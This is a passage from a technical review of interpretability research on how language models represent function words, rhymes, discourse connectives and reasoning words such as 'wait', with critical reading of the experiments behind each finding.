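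The important position here is the function word "is". The features active there were found with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. In the accountant example, features for accountants and accounting activated other features that promote "an".

They then switched off such noun features in cases where the model had chosen correctly. The probability of the right article fell in the "an" cases but hardly changed in the "a" cases. Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features' strength by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Doing the same to random features didn't help. So "a" seems to be the default, much as singular is for verbs in Pythia-70M, and the noun features seem to matter when the right article is "an".

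The noun features seem to raise the score of "an" partly through the features that promote an article, not only directly. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen to isolate the direct effect, and the effects became much weaker. When the 4B and 8B models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer noun features active than when they chose "an" correctly. The 14B model had many active in both cases.

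With the accountant, it's hard to separate anticipation from context. The description already contains the idea of accounting, so a feature for it at "is" could both carry over the description and predict the noun. A second task separates them better. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because one dog remains. The number 1 doesn't appear in the text, so a feature for it at "there" can't be a copy of an earlier word. Hanna and Ameisen found such features, and changing them affected the choice of "is". These features were less common for larger numbers. The smallest models again got the number right but produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

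The method worked less well in Spanish and Chinese. In Spanish, the model has to choose "el" or "la" to match the gender of the coming noun. No model reached 60 percent on the "la" cases, and the interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen think this is mainly because few noun features were active. In Chinese, counting requires a word that depends on the kind of noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for the expected noun with those for a second noun produced the second noun's counting word in 20 percent of cases in the weakest model and 52 percent in the strongest, though this test used only ten sentences.

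Adding a noun feature also doesn't always make a model write an article before the noun. When Hanna and Ameisen added noun features to models that were continuing children's stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Steering towards "night" with some features from a separate poetry experiment could produce "in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 percent of the steered texts contained the chosen word, made sense and had suitable wording before that word.

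Researchers who labeled the feature for accountants by the words on which it fires most strongly would call it a content-word feature, even though it also fires on "is" and influences the next word there. Hanna and Ameisen found that noun features like this one appear to represent the noun in general, and not only when it is about to come next. Much of the information in a function word's vector may therefore be in features that researchers wouldn't label as function-word features.

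### Rhymes and line breaks

An article usually comes only one or two words before its noun. Rhyming couplets test whether models prepare further ahead and whether they use the end of a line to do so.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen, a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui (2026) add in *Where's the Plan?* that the model's planning appears to move to the newline between the two lines.

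Ma and Rui tested whether open models do the same, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. First they trained probes to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line from the vector at the newline. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line. That newline vector therefore held information about a word an average of eight tokens away. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone did.

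They then tested whether the models use this information. They took a prompt whose first line ends in a word such as "fright" and replaced the vectors at one position with those from a prompt that ends in "fear". If the model relies on that position, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". The table gives the percentage of completions whose rhyme changed this way when they replaced the vectors at every layer.

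| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. In that model, changing the last word of the line stopped having much effect around layer 30, about where changing the newline began to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer from the word to the newline to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Each result comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be chance. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that most open models up to 30 billion parameters keep using the last word of the line.

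This is a problem for the idea that function tokens gather context so that the model can use it from there. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the newline contains information about the rhyme, but the model uses the rhyming word itself. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy the information to the newline without any later step reading it. They also found that changing the comma just before the newline had almost no effect in Gemma-3-27B, the one model that does use the newline. So even in that model, the information isn't spread over all the punctuation there.

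Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between what a vector contains and what a model uses. They asked models to continue a story by introducing a new animal. A probe on the prompt's last token could often predict which animal Llama-3 8B would choose. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10 percent of the continuations switched to that animal. The choice seems to depend more on the rest of the prompt than on its last token.

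### Very large activations and attention sinks

Some activity at full stops, newlines and other tokens with little content may represent neither grammar nor meaning. One reason is the way attention works. If $s_{ij}$ measures how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

These shares always add up to 1, so a head must attend to some token. When no earlier token is relevant, it can attend to one whose contribution barely changes the result. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and it is often the first token of the text.

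Hanna and Ameisen saw this in their couplets. Near the end of the second line, some heads attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the features that signal an approaching line end, attention moved from the end of the first line to the marker that begins the text. The marker contains no information about the rhyme, so the heads presumably weren't retrieving anything from it.

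Zhang and colleagues count two related findings as support for their hypothesis. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few unusually large activations often occur at the first token, at full stops and at newlines. Other work shows that separators receive more attention than their lack of meaning would suggest.

The first token can't store earlier context, because under causal attention nothing comes before it. Its large activations must do something else, perhaps make the token an effective sink. At a full stop in the middle of a text, large activations could store context or just make the token a sink. One could test this by replacing the vector at the full stop with one from an unrelated text. The model's predictions should change if the full stop stores context and stay much the same if it is only a sink. The results for the newline in couplets show that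 such a test can come out differently for different models.

SAEs have to reconstruct large activations too, and a feature that does this might fire strongly on nearly every full stop and look like a feature for sentence boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues' component that helps attention heads find recent commas and full stops may also direct attention more than it represents what the punctuation means.

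### Whether context excludes structure

In "I know who the man liked", the signal that Boguraev and colleagues changed at "the" came from "who". This signal carries context, but it also concerns the structure of the clause, since it affects whether the model predicts an object after "liked". A feature on "the" can therefore depend on earlier words and still be grammatical. Evidence of that dependence doesn't show whether the feature reflects the topic, a particular noun or the kind of clause.

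Zhang and colleagues' explanation also relies on structure. They argue that function tokens divide a text into nested chunks, such as phrases, sentences and paragraphs. The token after a function token starts a new chunk, so predicting it requires understanding everything before it. This would make phrase boundaries the natural place to gather context. The explanation fits full stops and newlines better than prepositions, because the word after "the capital of" depends heavily on "capital".

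One could test whether models gather context at boundaries by comparing the same token at a boundary and elsewhere. If they do, a comma between two clauses should hold more information about the preceding text than a comma in "red, white and blue", and changing it should affect later predictions more. An "and" that joins two sentences could likewise be compared with one that joins two nouns. These comparisons would hold the token and its frequency constant, which the graph of tokens and features doesn't. None of the studies by Zhang and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen, or Ma and Rui made them.

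The couplet experiments show one way structure and context can work together at the same position. In the larger Qwen-3 models, some features at the last word of the first line mark the end of a line, and others represent the sound of the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, attention heads appear to use the end-of-line features to find that word and then copy the rhyme features from it. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the end-of-line features at the first line but left the rhyme features alone, fewer than 20 percent of the couplets rhymed, although all had rhymed before. When they boosted the end-of-line features early in the second line, the models ended the line too soon.

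In this case, the model can't make good use of the context without the structural marker. The context and the marker are both on the last word of the line, which is usually a content word, so a boundary doesn't need a function word to mark it. A preposition or "that" could work similarly, with one feature marking the start of a phrase and another carrying the subject's number. Marks and colleagues' boundary features in Pythia-70M might be an example, but their experiments don't show whether attention uses those features to find the number or the features carry it themselves.

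## Do features on connectives carry discourse relations?

Language models use connectives such as "so" and "but" to predict what comes next, but it is unclear whether any feature represents the discourse relation that the word signals. In one small model, about 200 internal connections account for most of the effect of swapping one connective for another. But the experiments that intervene on a model's activity use one connective per relation, so a feature that only detects the word could produce similar results to one that represents the relation.

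### Relations and the words that mark them

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), first released in 2008, is a large corpus hand-labelled for discourse relations. Prasad, Webber and Joshi write in *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation* that it focuses on relations marked by a connective and relations between neighbouring sentences. The PDTB sorts relations into four top classes, each divided into finer relations.

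| Class | How the two parts relate | Typical connectives | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | one event comes before, after or during the other | then, previously, while | The committee met, then it wrote the report. |
| Contingency | one is the reason for the other, or its result | because, so | The report was late because the committee was busy. |
| Comparison | the two contrast, or one denies what the other leads us to expect | but, however, by comparison | The report was late, but nobody complained. |
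| Expansion | one adds to the other, restates it or gives an example | and, in other words, for example | The report had errors. For example, it gave the wrong year. |

A connective narrows down the discourse relation but doesn't always determine it. "Since" marks time in "I have slept badly since I moved" and cause in "I'll stay, since you insist". *DiscoExplorer* (2026), a search tool for annotated corpora, finds "so" with three different kinds of explanation.

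Many discourse relations have no connective. In "The report was late. The committee had lost its notes", readers infer the cause. Researchers call such relations implicit and those with a connective explicit. Implicit relations are much harder for software to identify. The parser in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) labels about 90 percent of explicit relations correctly but only 68 percent of implicit ones.

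*What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (Liu, Wan and Strube, 2024) cites an earlier classifier that identified over 90 percent of explicit relations using only the connectives. On a test that uses only explicit relations, features that only detect connectives would therefore look very much like features that represent discourse relations.

A decoder processes "but" before the second clause, so it can only predict a contrast at "but", just as it can only predict a relative clause at "that".

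### Discursive circuits

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that respond to a change of connective. They had the model complete a sentence with one of two endings. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The first clause and the two options stay the same, so only the connective can explain a change of answer.

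They built such pairs for 13 PDTB relations. Each relation has one connective that signals it, such as "so" for result, and five alternatives that signal other relations. The original endings come from the corpora, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings.

The next step was to score every connection in the model, where a connection carries the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one. Miao and Kan ran the model on the "but" sentence while giving one connection $e$ the activity that it had in the "so" sentence. The connection's effect is

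$$g(e) = L(x_{\text{but}} \mid e = e_{\text{so}}) - L(x_{\text{but}})$$

where $L$ is the model's score for the canteen visit minus its score for the closed canteen. Like Marks and colleagues, they estimated these effects from slopes, which made the search about a thousand times faster. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit for that relation.

To test a circuit, they patched all its connections at once and measured how much of the model's normal preference came back:

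$$F = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's preference for the canteen visit after "so", and $\Delta L_{\text{patched}}$ is its preference after "but" with the circuit patched. With about 200 connections, $F$ averaged roughly 90 percent. Random sets of that size had almost no effect, and random sets began to help only beyond 1,000 connections.

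Miao and Kan also tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found for a task without discourse relations. That circuit helps the model predict "John" after "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to". On the connective task, it levelled off at about 50 percent, which Miao and Kan take as a sign that discourse requires separate abilities.

This gap is smaller than it looks, because $F$ doesn't start at zero. Before any patching, the model's output favors the closed canteen, so $F$ is negative. Based on the average scores Miao and Kan report, it would start near −93 percent. Rising from there to 50 percent covers about three quarters of the distance to the full model's score, and rising to 90 percent covers about 95 percent. For two of the 13 relations, those marked by "and" and "in other words", the "John" circuit matched or beat the discursive circuits. The case for discourse-specific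 machinery is stronger for contrast and cause, where the discursive circuits had a larger lead.

### Other frameworks and other layers

Miao and Kan also tested the PDTB circuits on texts from two other discourse frameworks and a newer PDTB-style corpus, after matching each relation to its nearest PDTB relation. The first framework, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), analyses the structure of a whole text, often by linking a central part to one that supports it. The second, Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), has its own set of relations, and the SDRT corpus they used consists of chat between players of the board game Catan.

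With about 200 connections, the PDTB circuits worked nearly as well as circuits found in the new texts. They transferred worst to the game chat, where 100 connections gave only 50 percent. Some failures involved exclamations such as "yay" or sentences without a subject, which are rare in the PDTB.

Miao and Kan suggest that the model may have one shared representation of discourse relations. However, they chose the connectives for the new texts by matching relations across frameworks, so RST and PDTB contrasts both use "by comparison", and SDRT explanations and PDTB reasons both use "because". They therefore tested the circuits on new subjects and styles, but with the same connectives.

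The circuits for any two relations also share about 80 to 120 of their 200 strongest connections, but circuits that share more don't transfer better to each other's relations. Some of the shared connections probably handle the task itself, which always requires the model to read a connective, compare two endings and choose one.

To find the connections specific to discourse, Miao and Kan built circuits for five other properties: synonyms, antonyms, negation, modal verbs such as "could", and pronouns that refer back to a name. In the lower layers, every connection in the discursive circuits also belonged to one of these five circuits. Connections found only in the discursive circuits ran mostly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20 of the model's 24. Miao and Kan conclude that the lower layers handle general linguistic information and that discourse appears higher up. But they count a connection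 as specific to discourse if it is absent from the other five circuits, so a connection that compares the two endings would count even if it had nothing to do with discourse.

### The relation or the word?

Fine-tuning is one of three choices in this experiment that make it hard to know what the circuits represent. Before Miao and Kan trained GPT-2 medium on the connective task, it chose correctly 46 percent of the time with the original connectives and 58 percent with the alternatives, where chance is 50 percent. Afterwards it scored 80 percent on both. The circuits may therefore reflect what the model learned from that training more than what it had learned from ordinary text.

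Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the endings under instructions that suggested negation or other signs of contrast for comparisons, specific causal events for cause, and concrete details for examples. A model could then learn to link "but" with endings that contain "not", whether or not they contrast with the first clause. Miao and Kan also wrote 65 endings by hand, and the circuits behaved similarly on them. The results are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o-mini's style, but human writers also tend to put negations after "but".

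Each relation has only one connective, so the circuit for result is always a circuit for "so", even though the other word in the pair varies. To separate the relation from the word, one could find a circuit with "so" and test it with "therefore" and "as a result". One could also test one word with two relations. For example, "since" probably marks time after "It has rained every day" but could well mark cause after "We stayed indoors". A circuit for the word should treat both uses the same way.

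Miao and Kan decided against SAEs because they wanted to understand how the whole model handles discourse, not local activity. Their circuits consist of connections between large parts of the model, so we can't tell which features those connections carry. Even if the circuits capture discourse relations, there may be no feature on "so" that represents one.

### "So", "yet" and the expected outcome

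A connective's effect can depend on the clause before it. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) built the test in *For What Reason?* around this dependence, asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to fill a blank with "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was ____ to join the team". The table shows the expected answers.

| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
| --- | --- | --- |
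| positive ("John studied hard") | able | unable |
| negative ("She breaks rules") | unable | able |

Adding "not" to the first clause reverses the answers again. A model that had only learned to link "so" with "able" would fail on half of these sentences. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

Bhattacharyya and Wein then patched activity between the "so" and "yet" versions of 30 test sentences. Patching at the connective affected Llama's answer only in the early and middle layers, while patching at the last token of the prompt began to reverse the answer around layer 15 of 32. So the information that the answer depends on seems to leave the connective by the middle of the network. Changing the MLP outputs had little effect, which fits with attention moving information between tokens.

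They interpret the early effect as a sign that these layers encode a local meaning such as cause or contrast. But a detector for the word "so" would also have an early effect if later layers combined its output with the tone of the first clause. The varied design doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because the main patching results use positive verbs, for which "so" always requires "able".

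The vector at the connective contains information beyond the word itself. Probes on attention heads around layer 10 could classify the first clause as positive or negative from the heads' activity at "so" or "yet". A third possibility, then, is that the connective's vector represents the expected outcome. At "so" in "John studied hard, so", the model could represent "something good follows" rather than "a result follows".

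Copying the vector at "so" from this sentence into "She breaks rules, yet" would help show whether the vector carries the relation or a good outcome. If it carries the relation, the answer should change from "able" to "unable", because breaking rules isn't expected to lead to joining the team. If it carries a good outcome, the answer should remain "able". Bhattacharyya and Wein's pairs change either the connective or the negation, so they don't include this case.

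Some of the measured activity relates to the answer rather than the discourse relation. Several of Llama's attention layers pushed towards "unable" regardless of the right answer, and others always pushed towards "able".

### Probing relations in 13 languages

Connectives differ between languages, so a measure that works in several languages is less likely to depend on one word. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) mapped over 220,000 annotated relations from 13 languages onto 17 shared labels, then trained probes to predict the label from the attention patterns of 23 models.

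For each attention head, the probe received three numbers: the largest share of attention that any token gives another within the first stretch of text $S_1$, the same within the second stretch $S_2$, and the largest share from the second to the first:

$$c = \max_{i \in S_2,\; j \in S_1} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. Only attention connects the two stretches of text, so attention patterns should reflect the discourse relation between them.

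A probe on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters classified 49.1 percent of relations correctly, and probes on larger models scored up to about 9 points higher. A classifier designed for this task scored 47.9 percent when trained on all the languages together and 17.8 points higher when trained on each dataset separately. With 17 labels, these scores are well above random guessing, but even the best probes misclassified about two relations in five.

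Eichin and colleagues also trained a probe on English alone, using Aya-23-35B. The probe reached 48.2 percent on Portuguese and 49 percent on Spanish, so it can't have depended on English connectives. It might still have relied on heads that respond the same way to "but" and its translations. Some of the test relations were explicit, and Eichin and colleagues note that connectives make those considerably easier to classify.

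They also probed Aya layer by layer. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15, then fell somewhat in later layers for most European languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai. Accuracy for contrast and concession was highest around layers 10 to 20. These results broadly agree with Miao and Kan's on the importance of middle layers, but they show where the model attends, not what the vector at a connective contains.

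### What models infer from a connective

If a model has a feature for the meaning of a connective such as "although", it should be able to use that meaning on unfamiliar subjects. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tests this with invented words, so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of what the words refer to. For example, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables.

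The test covers 41 connectives in 740 statements, with each statement placed in 12 differently worded prompts. Every question has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50 percent. Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models from the Qwen-2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One was a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

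| Relation | Example | Correct inference | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Wugs are leafy vegetables. | 13 of 17 models at least 5 points above chance; only the reasoning model above 75% for both reason and result |
| Concession | Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Wugs are leafy vegetables. | all models at chance |
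| Example | I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice. | Daxes are wugs. | most models at chance; reasoning model 82% |
| Time | Daxday happened once Wugfest took place. | Wugfest started first. | large differences between models and connectives |

Models did especially badly when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, and some scored below 50 percent. Ignoring the connective would have this effect. Someone who hates leafy vegetables would normally prefer other things, so a model that relied only on "hate" and "prefer" would systematically give the wrong answer.

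A model could score highly on connectives such as "then" by relying on word order, without understanding them. These connectives present events in the order they happened, so always naming the event mentioned first scores 92.5 percent. Doing the same for connectives that reverse the order, such as "after", scores 56.4 percent.

Neither model size nor connective frequency explained the results. When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "I prefer mangos to kale", accuracy rose and larger models did better, though accuracy improved least for concession. This suggests that models often answer such questions correctly by using information about things like mangos rather than by drawing the inference from the connective.

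A failure on this test doesn't prove that a model lacks a feature for concession. To answer correctly, the model also has to combine the relation with "hate" and "prefer", and it could fail at any of these steps. But if one of these models has a feature that fires on "although", we have little reason to assume that the feature carries the word's full meaning. The results don't extend to the much larger models now in use.

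Earlier work also found that models handle some relations better than others. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) hid the connective in real sentences and found that encoders preferred the right one about half the time, well above chance, with large differences between relations. *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) removed connectives before turning sentences into vectors and found that contrast relations depended most on the connective.

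### The same relation without its connective

A feature for contrast, unlike one for the word "but", should be active even when two clauses contrast without a "but". No published study appears to have tested this for SAE features. LinguaLens includes features for discourse markers, but its scores don't separate the marker from the relation. Work on "wait" and "but" in reasoning text starts from the words themselves.

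Deleting a connective often changes the discourse relation, which complicates any test that deletes connectives to see which features stay active. When Liu and colleagues removed the connectives from 100 explicit examples, trained annotators gave 37 of them a different label. For example, if "then" links a fall in a bank's share price to advice to suspend dividends, it marks a sequence in time. Without "then", the sentences suggest that one event caused the other, so a feature for temporal relations should switch off.

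Adding a connective to relations that lack one is safer. PDTB annotators have already supplied a suitable connective for each implicit relation. Liu and colleagues found that adding it changed a classifier's prediction in only about 5 percent of cases, while removing the connective from explicit examples changed the prediction in about 30 percent.

The content of the clauses must not give the answer away either. Suppose we use these four pairs:

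| | Nobody complained. | Everybody complained. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The report was late. | contrast | result |
| The report was early. | result | contrast |

Each word appears equally often in both relations, so a feature for "nobody" or "late" can't be mistaken for a feature for contrast. Each pair also needs a version with an explicit connective, such as "The report was late, but nobody complained" or "The report was late, so everybody complained".

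In a decoder, the end of the second sentence is the place to measure, because the unmarked version doesn't contain enough information to identify the relation before then. The strengths below are invented averages at the final full stop.

| Invented feature | Contrast with "but" | Contrast unmarked | Result with "so" | Result unmarked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier "but" | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
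| Any earlier connective | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| "Nobody" | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Contrast | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first row is possible because attention can carry information about "but" to the full stop. Only the last feature follows the relation in both versions. If no feature behaves like this, the model may not have detected the unmarked contrast, so the test should include a check that it did. One check is to append "This was" and see whether "surprising" is more likely after the contrasts than after the results. Removing the contrast feature should then make "surprising" less likely in the unmarked pairs as well.

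A feature that fires on "but" needs a different test, since it can only represent an expected relation. If it represents an expected contrast, adding the feature after "The report was late," should make "nobody" more likely than "everybody", and adding it after "The report was early," should make "everybody" more likely than "nobody". A feature that makes "nobody" more likely in both cases probably reflects only which words tend to follow "but".

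## What do transition features in reasoning text detect?

Most transition features that researchers have tested respond to particular words or short phrases, such as "wait" or "first, I need to". In the strictest tests so far, none turned out to represent reasoning. Some may represent a discourse move, such as going back to check a step, but those tests weren't designed to detect that.

### Why "wait" and "but" attracted attention

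Reasoning models are trained partly by rewarding correct final answers, and their long solutions often change course. A model may finish a calculation, write "Wait, let me check my steps again", and then start a second calculation. "Wait" and "but" tend to introduce such reversals, while "so" and "therefore" introduce conclusions. If a model has a feature for backtracking, "wait" and "but" are obvious places to look for it.

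Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words that were much more frequent in the reasoning, removed those common in books, and chose ten that seemed to mark reasoning. An extended version (2025) lists them: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". "So" is missing, probably because it is too common, although the researchers made an exception for "but".

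The extended version also reports the effect of banning these words on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The ban lowered accuracy from 53.3 to 20.0 percent, while banning the same number of random words lowered it only to 48.6 percent on average. So the model's performance depends on being able to write such words. But a ban removes both the word and everything the model would have written after it, so it can't show what the model represents at "wait".

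### Features selected through reasoning words

To find features connected with the ten words, Galichin and colleagues gave every feature $i$ a score, which in simplified notation is

$$R_i = p_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{0.7} - p_i^{\text{far}}$$

$p_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average strength near the ten words, as a share of the total for all features, and $p_i^{\text{far}}$ is the same share everywhere else. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is divided among the ten words, from 0 (all of it near one word) to 1 (equal for all ten). A feature that is active near only one of the words can't score above zero. One that is equally active near two of them has an $H_i$ of 0.30, which multiplies the first term of its score by 0.43. A detector for a small group such as "maybe" and "perhaps" could therefore still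 score well.

They applied this score to an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They read examples for the top 200 features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Some fire in passages like "But I'm not entirely sure", and others where the model returns to the wording of the question, as in "But the problem states that".

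They then steered the model with each of the 46 features, first on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They tested the best nine further, along with one that made the reasoning shorter. The table shows four of the seven features for which they give full results. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

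| Feature added | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Tokens per AIME problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12,000 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11,100 |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that strengthening certain features makes the model reason for longer and that this goes along with better performance. But strengthening feature 61104, which produced the largest gain on AIME, made the reasoning slightly shorter. Most of the AIME gains are one or two problems out of 30. The researchers chose nine of the features for doing well on MATH-500, so the gains there are probably too high. They also don't compare any of these results with steering on random features.

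The unsteered scores are also puzzling. They are identical on all three benchmarks in both sets of results, although the steering results are majority votes over four answers and the word-ban results are supposedly for single answers. One of the labels is probably wrong. If the unsteered scores come from single answers, voting may explain part of the improvement from steering. If they come from votes, the drop from 53.3 percent somewhat overstates the damage from the ban, though the comparison with random words would still hold.

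Galichin and colleagues' better evidence against simple word detectors is a test of whether the features exist before a model is trained to reason. They trained an SAE on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with general text, then continued training it on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. None of the 46 features had a close match in the first SAE. Only 4 percent had one in the SAE trained further on the ordinary model with reasoning text, compared with 51 to 60 percent in the SAEs trained further on the reasoning model with reasoning text. A detector for the word "wait" should also have appeared when the ordinary model processed the same text. However, they acknowledge that training could have rotated a feature's direction, making an existing feature look new. The SAEs for the reasoning model on reasoning text had also gone through an extra round of training.

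### Uncertain positions

Connectives also stand out in how reasoning models learn. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, studied training in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and learns from those that reach the right answer. They measured how uncertain the model is about each token:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ at position $t$. This is the entropy of a prediction, whereas the entropy in Galichin and colleagues' score describes a feature.

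In about a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain of the next token. Another 20 percent were above 0.672. Among tokens frequent enough to measure, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", and verbs such as "suppose" and "define". Those with the lowest were mainly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning.

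Wang and colleagues then trained models using only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, the average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 70.7 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 61.4 to 64.4 percent for Qwen3-14B. It hardly changed for Qwen3-8B. Training on the other 80 percent gave considerably worse scores. Llama-3.1-8B also seemed to benefit from training on only the high-entropy tokens, but they consider this less convincing because the model scored poorly either way.

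So the learning that matters seems to happen where the model is uncertain. We can't attribute this learning to connectives in particular, because many other tokens are in the top 20 percent by entropy and none of the training runs used connectives alone. Wang and colleagues also stress that entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of a word, so "because" may be a fork in one sentence and nearly certain in another.

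The model chooses "wait" from the vector at the previous token, often a full stop or a line break, so a feature that leads to "wait" would fire before the word, like the neuron for "an" in GPT-2 Large. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looks for features at this earlier point. It uses crosscoders, relatives of SAEs, to learn a shared dictionary for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and finds a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Steering these features produced different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling facts, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. This suggests that the model may have information about what kind of reasoning comes next before it writes "wait", though steering can't show that it normally uses the features this way.

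### How Ma and colleagues chose their candidates

Ma and colleagues asked whether features like these represent reasoning or only the language that goes with it. They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire much more on reasoning than on other text, not fire on other text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore", and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

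They took reasoning from two collections, one of difficult maths problems and one of general questions, and used web text for comparison. Each passage was at most 64 tokens long. For every feature, they recorded the highest strength in each passage and calculated Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{web}}}{s}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the average strengths and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. They usually kept the 100 features with the largest $d$. In the main experiments, these averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features did distinguish the two kinds of text.

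Ma and colleagues repeated this in 22 configurations. In 14 of them, they ran both collections through three layers of Gemma-3-12B, three layers of Gemma-3-4B, and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The DeepSeek layer and its SAE are the same ones Galichin and colleagues used. Six more configurations cover Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma-2 models, and the last two use other ways of ranking features.

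In the Gemma-3 models, the lists for maths and general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features, depending on the model and layer. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, so most of the candidates were probably specific to a subject or style.

### Inserting a few tokens

Ma and colleagues next inserted each feature's strongest tokens into web text. They tried eight methods, including putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, and adding short phrases of two or three tokens. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect. They called a feature token-driven if the insertion raised its activation by a $d$ of at least 0.8, and weakly token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.2.

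| Model | Features with $d$ of at least 0.8 (%) | Features with $d$ of at least 0.2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23–54 | 45–83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39–66 | 72–90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46 | 59–77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37 | 67–83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8 | 43–46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2 | 43–56 |

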